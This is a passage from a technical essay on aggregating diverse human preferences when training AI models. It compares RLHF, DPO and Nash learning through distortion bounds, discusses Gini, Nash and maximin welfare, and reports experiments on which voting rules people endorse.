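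The result also depends on which options are included. Suppose the developer extends the warnings dial from 10 to 20. None of the five people wants a setting above 10, but for those who want few warnings, the new settings are worse than anything on the old dial, so rescaling shrinks the differences between their other options. A step now counts for 1/19, 1/18 and 1/17 for the people at 1, 2 and 3, and for 1/12 and 1/10 for those at 8 and 10. The last two add up to more than the first three, so the best setting moves from 3 to 8.

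Rescaling doesn't stop people from exaggerating their ratings of answers between the two ends of the scale either. Suppose three people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.9, while two people value B at 1 and A at 0. Honest ratings give B 4.7 points and A 3. If the three people rate B at 0 instead, A wins 3 to 2. Each of the three gains 0.1, and each of the other two loses 1.

One remedy is to give each answer its median rating. According to a result by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the median gives people no reason to misreport if they only want each answer's collective rating to be close to their own. Under a set of reasonable conditions, the only rules with this property take the median or another fixed position in the list of ratings, such as the second highest. But the incentive to exaggerate can return once the collective ratings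 decide a winner. The median also discards the information that made the sum attractive. Here, even with honest ratings, the median is 1 for A and 0.9 for B, so A wins.

### What rankings leave out

Most training data contain no ratings, and rankings alone don't determine utilities. In the painkiller example, three of the five people ranked the answers A, B, C and the other two ranked them B, C, A. These rankings fit the utilities above, with B well ahead of A, but they also fit utilities where the first three people value B at only 0.1.

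| | Total for A | Total for B | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three value B at 0.9 | 3 | 4.7 | B |
| The three value B at 0.1 | 3 | 2.3 | A |

C never wins, because everyone prefers B to it. A rule that uses only rankings must treat the two cases alike, so it will be wrong in one of them.

People's choices are also noisy, which helps in principle, because someone who barely prefers an answer will pick it less consistently than someone who strongly prefers it. If a developer saw the same person make the same comparison many times, it could estimate how strong that person's preference is. But developers usually pool single choices from many people, and Halpern and colleagues explain that developers can't work out average utility from the pooled percentages.

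Suppose again that 60 per cent of annotators pick the plain answer over one with a warning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this could happen if everyone prefers the plain answer by about 0.41 points. About the same split would result if four fifths prefer the plain answer by 1.1 points and one fifth prefer the warning by 6, but the average preference would then favour the warning by 0.32 points. These two populations can't be distinguished by collecting more labels of the same kind.

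### Distortion

A rule that can't always find the best option may still guarantee a fairly good one. Its distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility it delivers. A rule with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best average, and one with a distortion of 2 may achieve only half of it.

In the five-person example, suppose each person's utilities run from 0 for their worst answer to 1 for their best. If a rule picks A, the worst case is that the three people who rank A first like B almost as much. B's total utility would then be almost 5 and A's would be 3, a ratio of about 1.67. If the rule picks B, the worst case is that those three people value B at almost nothing. A's total would then be 3 and B's about 2, a ratio of about 1.5. B, which the Borda rule picks, is therefore the safer single answer. A lottery that picks A with probability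 5/11 and B with probability 6/11 lowers the worst-case ratio to about 1.22.

These figures are low because there are so few options. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that when people's choices contain no noise, the distortion of even the best non-random voting rule grows with the square of the number of options, and the Borda rule's distortion is infinite.

Gölz and colleagues find much better guarantees by assuming that choices are noisy. In their model, each person's utility for each answer lies between 0 and 1. A person picks answer x over answer y with probability σ(s(u(x) − u(y))), where s measures how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. If people pick an answer with utility 0 over one with utility 1 in 1 per cent of comparisons, s is ln 99, or about 4.60.

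This probability levels off as the difference in utility grows. When s is 4.60, someone with a difference of 0.5 picks the answer they prefer 91 per cent of the time, and someone with a difference of 1 does so 99 per cent of the time. The share of people picking x therefore gives too little weight to strong preferences. If the probability rose in a straight line with the difference in utility, that share would reveal the average difference.

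Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can avoid distortion. For example, suppose about 19 per cent of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 81 per cent value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, so people's choices between any two answers split 50–50. The special answer has an average utility of 0.187, about 2.3 times the 0.081 of each other answer. But the data don't show which answer is special, and when there are many answers, a guess will almost always miss it.

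As the majority's utilities shrink towards 0, this ratio approaches

D = (s/2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ)/(1 − e⁻ˢ).

When s is 4.60, D is 2.30 × 1.02, or about 2.35. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D when there are many answers. If people make more comparisons, a sophisticated method might find the special answer by tracking which choices came from the same person. Even then, the bound holds for any rule that gives no more than an even share of the probability to an answer that loses to every other. RLHF and Nash learning are both such rules.

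| Method | No limit on drift from the starting model | Limited drift |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At most D², and at least about s when s is large | Can grow exponentially with s |
| Nash learning from human feedback | D | D |

For s = 4.60, D² is about 5.5. Without a limit on drift, RLHF therefore guarantees at least 18 per cent of the best possible average utility, while Nash learning guarantees 43 per cent.

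### Why limited drift hurts RLHF

Developers normally use a drift penalty, so the last column is closer to practice. RLHF can do badly in that case because the scores it fits depend on which answers people compared.

Suppose that nearly all comparisons involve an excellent answer C, but the starting model usually writes A or B and the penalty keeps it from moving to C. With s at 4.60, suppose 96 per cent of people value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while the other 4 per cent value B at 1 and A and C at 0. B then beats C 4.9 per cent of the time, mostly because of the 4 per cent who favour it, and A beats C 4.6 per cent of the time. The reward model therefore scores B above A, and training pushes the assistant towards B, even though A's average utility is about 0.21, five times B's 0.04. With s at 10, an example of the same form gives A about 600 times the average utility of B.

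If developers choose the pairs to compare in a correlated way, instead of drawing each answer independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. The examples of high distortion depend on a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model tends to give. Many developers avoid the worst of this mismatch by comparing answers from the model they are about to train. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the compared answers match the model's exactly.

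Nash learning, which trains an assistant to hold its own against rival versions of itself, doesn't have this problem. The proof is short:

1. The trained assistant wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any rival that stays within the same limit on drift. One of these rivals is the assistant with the highest possible average utility.
2. Each unit of average utility that the trained assistant provides can raise its win rate by at most s/4, because σ is steepest at 0, where its slope is 1/4.
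3. Each unit of average utility that the rival provides lowers that win rate by at least σ(s) − ½.
4. To win half the time, the trained assistant's average utility times s/4 must therefore be at least the rival's times σ(s) − ½.

When s is 4.60, these factors are 1.15 and 0.49, so the best rival's average utility is at most 2.34 times (1.15/0.49) the trained assistant's.

This guarantee is a good reason to use Nash learning if the aim is to protect average utility against unfavourable data. It doesn't show that Nash learning does better on typical data. It also assumes that s is the same for everyone, which means counting people who choose more consistently as caring more, as averaging fitted weights also does. This assumption is how the model compares utilities between people, and the developer still has to defend it.

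### Learning the average

Gölz and colleagues measure how much average utility existing methods can lose. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) ask what it would take to maximise average utility. They divide users into types and give each type its own reward function.

They first argue that a weighted average of these rewards is the only sensible single objective for comparison data. Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. If we add 10 to Ben's reward for every answer, Ben's choices stay the same, but Ben may no longer be the worst-off person. An objective that protects the worst off, or multiplies people's rewards together, could then pick a different answer even though the data haven't changed. A weighted average would still rank the answers in the same order. Equal weights for all users are the natural choice, because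 unequal ones would need a special justification.

This argument concerns what the data can support, so a developer with better data could pursue other aims. Shirali and colleagues themselves say that the choice is social and political, and that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

Even so, standard training doesn't maximise the average. Shirali and colleagues study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the assistant to fit people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Like RLHF, it favours answers with higher Borda scores. They give an example with three equally common types of user who want summaries of different lengths.

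| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward. But if people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, medium summaries win 50.3 per cent of their comparisons against each of the others, so DPO favours them. Two types of people prefer medium to short by 1 point, and each picks medium 73 per cent of the time. The third type prefers short by 3 points, but its probability of picking short can't exceed 100 per cent, so its stronger preference doesn't count in full.

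The outcome also depends on which answers people compare. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. In simulated comparisons, changing how often each option appeared could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions, and the top option for 136 of those. The average reward doesn't depend on how often options appear.

### What labels from the same person add

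Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. Even knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person helps, because it shows whether a close result reflects indifference or disagreement between people.

The two populations that both pick the plain answer 60 per cent of the time can be told apart if each person makes the comparison twice, independently. If everyone has the same mild preference, 36 per cent of people will pick the plain answer both times. If four fifths mildly prefer it and one fifth strongly prefer the warning, about 45 per cent will do so. The excess over 36 per cent measures how much people's preferences differ.

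In practice, people would remember their first choice, so asking them twice would make their preferences look too firm. The method instead collects pairs of answers from the same person to different questions, and trains a model to predict how one person will answer any two questions. The developer then uses the model to predict how a person would answer the same question if asked twice, and corrects DPO with that prediction. In a simulation with three types of user, the correction moved the assistant away from the compromise that DPO favoured and towards the answers with the highest average reward. The correction is approximate and works less well when people differ greatly.

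If every type labels every pair, the developer can recover the average exactly by keeping only the pairs on which all types agree. The probability that everyone picks x is the product of σ(d) over the types, where d is how much each type prefers x to y, and the probability that everyone picks y is the product of σ(−d). The ratio of the first to the second is e raised to the sum of the differences, so the developer can take its logarithm and divide by the number of types to get the average.

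The three types' utility differences between short and medium summaries are −1, 3 and −1 in favour of short, which add up to 1. Short therefore wins e/(1 + e), or 73 per cent, of the unanimous cases, although it narrowly loses in the pooled data. But the types agree only about 9 per cent of the time, so the developer must discard the other 91 per cent of the labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no method that trains the assistant directly on such labels can use the discarded ones and still guarantee finding the best behaviour.

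They tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open language model, for three simulated types of annotator who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Using only unanimous labels raised agreement with the true average reward from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent for a reward model, and from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent for DPO. The test favoured the method because it drew new labels for each pair until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real annotators.

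A less wasteful option is to train a reward model for each type, average the models' scores, and use the average to relabel the data. This uses every label, but the developer has to know who belongs to which type and train several models.

Halpern and colleagues describe other ways to learn more from each person. Under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, a developer can work out the whole mix of preferences in the population by asking each person to make two comparisons or to pick the best of three answers. How long someone takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel. A developer who wants to claim that a default maximises average utility therefore needs to record who gave each label and ask each person more than one question.

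## Giving more weight to the worst off: Gini, Nash and maximin rules

The utilitarian rule counts a point of utility the same whoever gets it. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 points to everybody with one worth 3 points to half the people and 1 point to the other half. The averages are equal, so the sum ranks the two answers equally, although many people would think the first one fairer. The generalised Gini function, Nash welfare and maximin all rank the first answer higher because they favour people who have less. Unlike the sum, they depend on how well off each person is at the start as well as on what each person gains or loses.

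### The generalised Gini function

John Weymark proposed the generalised Gini welfare function in 1981. It lists people's utilities from lowest to highest, multiplies each by a fixed weight, and adds up the results. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) requires the weights to be positive, to fall at every step down the list, and to add up to 1. The function treats everyone alike because each weight is tied to a place in the list rather than to a particular person.

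With the standard Gini weights, place i in a list of n people gets (2(n − i) + 1)/n². For five people, the weights are 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, each divided by 25. Setting 5 on the warnings dial gives utilities of 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8, so its Gini welfare is

(9 × 5 + 7 × 6 + 5 × 7 + 3 × 7 + 1 × 8)/25 = 151/25 = 6.04.

These weights can be read as probabilities. If two of the five people are drawn at random, with replacement, Gini welfare is the average utility of whichever is worse off. The worst-off person sets the result in nine of the 25 equally likely pairs, the next person in seven, and the others in five, three and one.

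The lower of two utilities a and b is (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2. If we average this over all the draws, the first part gives the mean utility μ and the second gives half the average gap between people. The Gini index G, best known as a measure of income inequality, is the average gap divided by 2μ. Therefore

Gini welfare = μ(1 − G).

At setting 5, the mean is 6.6 and the average gap is 1.12, so G is about 0.085 and welfare is again 6.04.

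Setting 5 is also the best. Turning the dial up helps the people at 10 and 8, whose weights are 9 and 3, and hurts those at 1, 2 and 3, whose weights are 7, 5 and 1. The losses outweigh the gains by 13 to 12. If we turn it down instead, the person at 8 becomes worse off than the person at 2, so these two swap weights. The losses then outweigh the gains by 14 to 11.

### Nash welfare and maximin

Nash welfare is the product of people's utilities. It is different from Nash learning, though both are named after the mathematician John Nash. With two people, an answer worth 2 to each scores 4, and an answer worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other scores 3. An extra point raises the product by a larger percentage if it goes to someone who has little.

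For settings x between 3 and 8, the five utilities are 11 − x, 12 − x, 13 − x, x + 2 and x. The product is largest where the percentage gains from turning the dial up equal the percentage losses:

1/x + 1/(x + 2) = 1/(11 − x) + 1/(12 − x) + 1/(13 − x).

The solution is about 4.3.

Maximin chooses the setting that is best for whoever is worst off. At setting x, the person at 1 gets 11 − x and the person at 10 gets x, so maximin chooses 5.5, where the two are equal and everyone else does better. The other three ideal points could be anywhere between 1 and 10 without changing the result, but the person at 1 could bring the dial down to 5 by claiming an ideal point of 0.

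Here is how all the rules treat the same five people.

| Rule | Setting | Average utility | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule (median) | 3 | 7.00 | 3.0 |
| Borda rule, all settings from 0 to 10 listed | 3 | 7.00 | 3.0 |
| Utilitarian sum | 3 | 7.00 | 3.0 |
| Nash welfare | 4.3 | 6.74 | 4.3 |
| Mean of the ideal points | 4.8 | 6.64 | 4.8 |
| Gini welfare | 5 | 6.60 | 5.0 |
| Maximin | 5.5 | 6.50 | 5.5 |
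| Random dictatorship (expected utilities) | 1, 2, 3, 8 or 10 | 6.16 | 4.8 |

Between settings 3 and 5.5, each step up gives the worst-off person one point and lowers the group's total by one point, a small loss for the help it gives. The choice among settings 4.8, 5 and 5.5 also makes little difference to Gini welfare, which is 6.02, 6.04 and 6.02 respectively.

### How large a minority has to be

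The five-person example obscures a large difference between these rules, because each person is a fifth of the group. Suppose instead that a minority of a large population wants setting 10 and everyone else wants setting 1.

| Share who want 10 | Sum | Nash | Mean | Gini | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 20% | 1 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 30% | 1 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
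| 40% | 1 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Maximin moves the dial to 5.5 even when the minority is one person in a million, which leaves everyone else 4.5 points worse off. That is hard to defend for a warnings default, and in real data that person might be an annotator who clicked at random. Under Nash welfare, the dial moves gradually with the minority's size once the minority passes 9 per cent.

The Gini rule does nothing for a minority smaller than about 29 per cent, but gives a larger one as much as maximin does. Below setting 5.5, the minority is worse off, so its share of the total weight is the chance that at least one of two random draws picks a member of it. This chance exceeds one half once the minority passes that size. The rule may therefore fail to help the small groups that a developer adopted it to protect.

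### Weights from ranks or from levels

Nash welfare and maximin belong to another family, the isoelastic welfare functions, also known as Atkinson functions or power means:

W = ((1/n) Σ u^(1−a))^(1/(1−a)).

The number a measures aversion to inequality. The formula gives the average at a = 0 and approaches the lowest utility as a grows without limit. As a approaches 1, it gives the nth root of the product of the n utilities, which ranks options the same way as Nash welfare. On the dial, the best setting stays at 3 until a is almost 0.5. It is 4.3 for a = 1, 4.9 for a = 2 and 5.3 for a = 5.

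The Gini family has a similar control. In *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus*, Adachi, Chau and colleagues (2025) make each weight a fixed fraction ρ of the one before it. Setting ρ to 1 gives the sum, and setting it close to 0 gives maximin. They argue that choosing one number is much easier than choosing a whole aggregation function. On the dial, lowering ρ moves the result from 3 to 4.5, then to 5, then to 5.5, with nothing in between. Gini rules jump because their weights change only when two people swap places in the list.

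The Gini and isoelastic families also differ in whether the size of a gap affects the weights. Under Nash welfare, a small gain for someone with 3 points counts as much as a gain 3⅓ times as large for someone with 10. If the two people have 6.9 and 7.1 points, their gains count almost equally. Under the standard Gini weights for five people, a gain for the worst-off person counts nine times as much as one for the best-off person, however small the gap between them. For a default where everybody is doing fairly well, the isoelastic weights seem more reasonable, because a trivial difference in points doesn't produce a large difference in weight.

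### Transfers and bystanders

The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle is a common test of whether a rule cares about equality. It requires that an outcome improve when utility moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one, as long as the amount is smaller than the gap between them. *Maximizing p-Mean Social Welfare in the High-Multiplicity Setting* (2026) gives a one-line proof that Nash welfare passes for a transfer of one unit. If one person has x and another has y, the product changes by

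(x − 1)(y + 1) − xy = x − y − 1,

which is positive whenever the gap is more than 1. Gini functions with strictly falling weights pass too. The sum is indifferent to all such transfers, and maximin is indifferent unless the transfer raises the lowest utility.

Another test is separability, which requires that people who are equally well off under two options have no effect on the choice between them. Suppose Ana gets 4 points from a plain answer and 5 from one with a warning, while Ben gets 8 from the plain answer and 6 from the one with a warning. Chloe gets the same from both. For three people, the Gini weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9.

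If Chloe has 1 point, she gets the largest weight, and Ana and Ben get weights of 3 and 1. The warning then wins by 21 (3 × 5 + 6) to 20 (3 × 4 + 8). If Chloe has 10 points, Ana and Ben get weights of 5 and 3, and the plain answer wins by 44 to 43. Nash welfare picks the plain answer in both cases, because 4 × 8 is more than 5 × 6. Maximin picks the warning if Chloe has 10 points but ranks the two options equally if she has 1.

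Someone who thinks fairness is about relative position may accept this, since Chloe's level affects where Ana and Ben stand in the group. But it is awkward in practice because a developer has to measure the welfare of people the choice doesn't affect. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) cites a result that every welfare function with six desirable properties is isoelastic. Gini functions aren't isoelastic because they aren't separable.

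### Scales and zero points

Each of these rules also depends on how we measure utility. The next table shows what happens on the dial if we multiply the utilities of the person at 10 by five, or add 10 points to everyone's utility at every setting.

| Rule | Original setting | Person at 10 multiplied by five | Everyone raised by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Nash | 4.3 | 4.3 | 3 |
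| Gini | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Maximin | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

A longer scale helps the person at 10 under the sum, as before. It hurts them under the Gini rule and maximin, because someone with 15 points at setting 3 looks well off and loses priority. It doesn't change which setting Nash welfare selects, since multiplying one person's utilities by five multiplies every setting's product by five. Nash welfare, like majority rule, therefore doesn't need a common unit of utility.

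Nash welfare needs a meaningful zero instead. Adding 10 points to everyone's score shrinks the percentage differences between people, and the rule then picks the same setting as the sum. In bargaining theory, zero is what each person gets if there is no agreement. For an assistant, zero could be what each person gets with no assistant or with the current default, and these two choices can lead to different settings.

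It therefore matters what we mean by saying that the person at 10 cares five times as much. Multiplying their utilities by five gives them 50 points at setting 10, so they are delighted there and comfortable elsewhere. Suppose instead that they get 10 points at setting 10 and lose five for each step away from it. They are miserable at low settings, and the best setting is about 8.9 under Nash welfare, 8.8 under Gini and 8.5 under maximin. The gaps between settings are the same in both cases, so we can't distinguish the cases using comparisons of answers.

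### Why one comparison per person is not enough

Suppose half the population values answers A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, use this example to show what is lost when comparisons are pooled. All three answers have the same average value, and every pair splits 50–50, so a reward model fitted to the pooled data would not favour B. Nash welfare and maximin both pick B, which gives each group ½, while A and C leave one group with nothing. But a developer can apply these rules only if it knows that there are two opposed groups, and the pooled data can't show this because they would look the same if everyone were indifferent.

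Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, work out how much a developer has to ask people. They describe each person by a list of weights on an answer's features, as in the averaging of moral weights, and give every list the same length. One comparison per person is enough for the developer to learn the population's average weights, and so to maximise the sum, but not to learn how widely people's weights vary around that average.

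Consider two populations and two features, caution and detail. In the first population, half the people want as much caution as possible, half want as little as possible, and nobody cares about detail. In the second, people are split in the same way over detail, and nobody cares about caution. The developer asks two questions:

1. Do you prefer an answer that is cautious and detailed, or one that is neither?
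2. Do you prefer an answer that is cautious but brief, or one that is detailed but not cautious?

Each question splits both populations 50–50, so the developer can't tell which population they face if each person answers only one question. They can tell if each person answers both. In the first population, everyone who picks the first option in one question also picks it in the other, while in the second population those people pick the second option in the other question. The developer then knows that a very cautious answer would divide the first population and leave the second indifferent.

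Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, not just its spread. One comparison per person is also enough if people say only whether they strongly prefer one answer, for almost any threshold for what counts as "strongly". In the example, half of the first population would say they strongly prefer more caution, and nobody in the second would.

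These results assume that the developer can construct a comparison for any combination of features. Giving every list of weights the same length also assumes that everyone cares equally overall. The comparisons don't fix a zero point either, so Zhong and colleagues must choose one by adding a constant that keeps every reward positive. One way to avoid choosing a constant is to use what Ge and colleagues call risk-adjusted welfare, which is the average utility minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Raising everyone's utility by the same amount then doesn't change the ranking.

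### Choosing among a model's answers

The simplest way to apply a welfare function is to have a model generate several answers and use the function to choose one. Bakker and colleagues did this in 2022 with statements meant to win agreement in small groups. They recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, divided into 746 groups, to write short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter language model generated 16 candidate statements from each group's opinions. A reward model used each person's opinion to predict how much they would agree with each candidate, and a welfare function combined the predictions. For simplicity, Bakker and colleagues treated the predicted scores as comparable between people.

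People preferred the statements chosen by the utilitarian version more than 70 per cent of the time over those of a model that had only been prompted, and more than 65 per cent of the time over the best opinions written by people. A separate experiment compared the utilitarian, Nash and maximin functions and found no reliable difference in the average or the lowest agreement rating.

The choice of function could still matter despite this null result. A statement can leave out whatever people disagree about, so the candidate with the highest average may often also be the one with the fewest objections. The functions also selected from only 16 candidates, using imperfect predictions. A single AI behaviour setting that applies to everybody leaves less room to avoid disagreement than a statement does.

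### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, built maximin into training. They first prove a limit on how well a single reward model can represent diverse preferences. Their method then has two stages:

1. Learn several reward models, one for each type of annotator, without knowing who belongs to which type. The algorithm alternates between estimating which model best explains each annotator's choices and refitting the models.
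2. Train the assistant to maximise the lowest of the groups' expected rewards, instead of one pooled reward.

They tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model, and on the larger Tulu2-7B. *MPO* (2025), which proposes combining models already trained for different preferences, says the method they tested has notable practical limitations.

Using groups reduces the influence of a single odd annotator, but the result then depends on the grouping. Suppose the algorithm puts the people at 1, 2 and 3 on the dial in one group and those at 8 and 10 in another. Maximin over the groups' average utilities picks 5.5. If the algorithm instead puts the person at 10 alone and the other four together, the result is 6.3. The worst-off person, at 1, then gets 4.7 points instead of 5.5, but this doesn't show in the group's higher average.

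### Nash welfare with uncertain rewards

When a group has provided few labels, the developer may be badly wrong about what that group wants. Zhong and colleagues assume the developer knows which group each comparison came from. They estimate each group's reward function along with a range of plausible values, score each possible behaviour by the lowest Nash welfare consistent with those ranges, and choose the behaviour with the highest score.

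For example, suppose answer A is worth 8 to a large group and an estimated 5 to a small one, but its true value to the small group could be as low as 2. Answer B is worth 6 to the large group and an estimated 5 to the small one, but the second figure could be as low as 4. Multiplying the two groups' values puts A ahead by 40 to 30 if we use the estimates, but B ahead by 24 to 16 if we use the small group's lowest plausible values.

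They prove that the gap between the chosen behaviour's Nash welfare and the best achievable one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons from each group. If all the groups' feature weights are combinations of a few shared patterns, pooling the groups' comparisons to learn those patterns reduces the number needed from each group. With 1,000 features, three patterns and 100 groups, each group needs roughly a tenth as many, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that people label honestly and that the developer has already fixed the zero point.

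### Gini welfare over many decisions

A system that makes a series of decisions can be fair over time without being fair at each step. Suppose it has one point to give to Ana or Ben at each step. A Gini rule gives the point to whoever has fewer so far, so if Ana has 3 and Ben has 1, it goes to Ben. The best action therefore depends on past decisions, and a standard reinforcement learning policy, which uses only the current state, can't choose it.

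*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding each person's running total to the state. The method leaves the trained policy unchanged and trains a second, smaller network to estimate how each action would affect Gini welfare. During use, the system multiplies the policy's action probabilities by a factor based on those estimates. This improved Gini welfare in several test environments while largely preserving performance on the original task. The method needs a separate reward signal for each person during use, which a chat assistant rarely has.

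When a choice is random, Gini welfare can be calculated before or after the outcome is known. Suppose a coin toss gives 10 points to either Ana or Ben and nothing to the other. Before the toss, each expects 5 points, so the Gini welfare of their expected utilities is 5. After it, one has 10 points and the other has none, so with weights of ¾ for the worse off and ¼ for the better off, welfare is 2.5. Siddique and colleagues argue for the first calculation, which treats the coin toss as fair, as Diamond did with the kidney. It suits small benefits that even out over many conversations. For a rare and serious harm, the second calculation seems better, because the person who suffers it gets no comfort from having had an equal chance.

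### A floor under the sum

A developer can also maximise the utilitarian sum on the condition that nobody falls below a chosen floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues take this approach and prove that the solution also maximises a weighted sum, in which everyone keeps their original weight and only people exactly at their floor can get extra weight.

On the dial, a floor of 4 points moves the setting from 3 to 4. The person at 10 is then exactly at the floor and effectively counts twice. With that weight, the sum is the same at every setting from 3 to 8, so the choice among them depends on the floor.

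This approach has two advantages over maximin. It doesn't sacrifice the group's welfare to raise someone who is already above the floor, and it requires the developer to state what level of protection people are owed. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several floors:

- No one does worse than if the assistant picked between answers at random.
- No one does worse than under random dictatorship.
- No one loses more than a fixed share of the most they could gain.
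- Everyone gets at least the highest minimum that is achievable for all.

The mean, 4.8, is the only dial setting that meets the second floor. It leaves the people at 1 and 10 exactly as well off as random dictatorship does, and any other setting would make one of them worse off.

Setting the floor as high as it can go gives the maximin rule, which here uses the sum to break ties. On the dial, that floor is 5.5 points. Even a much lower floor can greatly reduce the sum if a few people want the opposite of what nearly everyone else wants. In one set of real preferences, such people accounted for most of the reduction.

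## Which rules people endorse when they decide for others

A developer who has to decide how much extra weight to give the worst off could try to infer a rule from the choices ordinary people make for others. Asking people for their favourite rule wouldn't help much, because they may follow a rule they can't name. In the experiment reported in *Interpreting the Will of the People* (Ambuehl and Bernheim, 2021), only 2 per cent of the students who were quizzed could name the Borda rule from a description.

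### Inferring a rule from choices

Ambuehl and Bernheim recruited 405 students in Zurich to act as planners for groups of five online workers. Each group had five jobs to share out, such as labelling images and filtering hate speech, and the planner saw how every worker ranked three ways of dividing them. An abstract symbol stood for each option, so planners couldn't dismiss a ranking because they disagreed with it. One planner in four had a real group, and nobody knew which choices might take effect.

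Even with five people and three options, there are about 3 × 10³⁵ possible rules that treat all people alike and all options alike, so the researchers started from 22 plausible rules and picked 17 profiles that help tell them apart. Fifteen of the 22 are scoring rules, which give an option 1 point from each person who ranks it first, s points from each who ranks it second, and nothing for last place. If s is 0, only first places count; if s is ½, the rule is the Borda rule; and if s is 1, the option with the fewest last places wins.

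One of the 17 profiles has the same form as the warnings dial when the only settings on offer are 2, 5 and 9.

| Ideal points | Ranking of the three settings |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2, 5, 9 |
| 8 and 10 | 9, 5, 2 |

If each second-place ranking earns s points, setting 2 gets 3 points, setting 9 gets 2, and setting 5 gets 5s, so setting 5 wins if s is above 0.6. Of these settings, majority rule, the Borda rule and the utilitarian sum all pick setting 2, while Nash welfare, Gini welfare and maximin pick setting 5. In the experiment, 61 per cent of planners chose the option that, like setting 5, everyone ranked second.

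In another profile, four people have the first ranking and one has the second. The compromise now wins only if 5s is more than 4, which means s must be above 0.8. Even so, 29 per cent of planners chose it. A planner who picks the compromise in the first profile but not in this one acts as if s lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Other profiles narrow the range and distinguish scoring rules from majority rules and runoffs.

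To allow for mistakes, the researchers assumed that each planner follows one rule most of the time and otherwise picks at random. They then assigned each planner the rule most likely to have produced that planner's choices. The assigned rules fit the choices well. 42 per cent of planners followed their rule perfectly, and the average planner's errors were equivalent to choosing at random in 1.7 of the 17 profiles.

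In this classification, 62.5 per cent of planners favoured compromise more strongly than the Borda rule, with s above ½. The two most common rules, Borda and the rule with s above 0.8, together accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of planners. Fewer than 5 per cent followed majority rule, and about 1 per cent counted only first places. The majority share rose to 10.6 per cent when it included every rule that picks the Condorcet winner when there is one, though some of that increase would occur by chance.

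A test with four options shows more clearly that people aren't interested in majorities. Option A beats every other option by three votes to two, but option B has better ranks overall.

| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2 people | 1 person | 1 person | 1 person |
| Option B | 2 people | 2 people | nobody | 1 person |

Sixty-nine per cent of planners chose B and 21 per cent chose A. Only 12 per cent chose the Condorcet winner in both this profile and a second one of the same kind.

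Students in Zurich might be unusual, so Ambuehl and Bernheim ran a shorter version with 805 people in the United States and 712 in Sweden, who decided which charity would receive a donation. The two countries' results were almost the same and resembled the students'. In the four-option test, 8 per cent of Americans and 6 per cent of Swedes consistently chose the Condorcet winner. The classification is rougher than in the student study because it uses seven three-option profiles instead of 17.

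Rules with s above ½ were about 14 percentage points less common when the students directed a donation to a Swiss political party than when they assigned jobs. Even so, a student's rule for jobs predicted that student's choices about parties much better than chance.

### Why the third option matters

In one of the profiles, three people rank the options B, A, C, one ranks them A, B, C, and one ranks them A, C, B. A majority prefers B to A, but 63 per cent of planners chose A, which nobody ranks last. When the researchers then made C unavailable, leaving only two options, planners' reluctance to follow the majority disappeared.

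| What the planner saw | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|
| All three options available | 63% | 37% |
| C unavailable, but still shown in the rankings | 57% | 43% |
| C removed from the rankings too | 1% | 99% |

These planners seem to reject Arrow's independence condition, under which the choice between A and B must not depend on where people rank C. Their behaviour makes sense if they use C's rank to judge how strongly people feel. The person who ranks B below even the unpopular C probably dislikes B a good deal, and the planner couldn't know this from the ranking of A and B alone.

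Ambuehl and Bernheim checked this explanation by asking planners how much workers would need to be paid to do their first-, second- and third-choice jobs. Planners who thought a second choice was nearly as good as a first tended to use a higher s, as the explanation predicts, but the link was weak and, for the job decisions alone, not statistically significant. Planners also used a similar s for jobs and for political donations, although their estimates for the two were unrelated. People therefore seem to care partly about how strongly they think others feel and partly about the ranks themselves.

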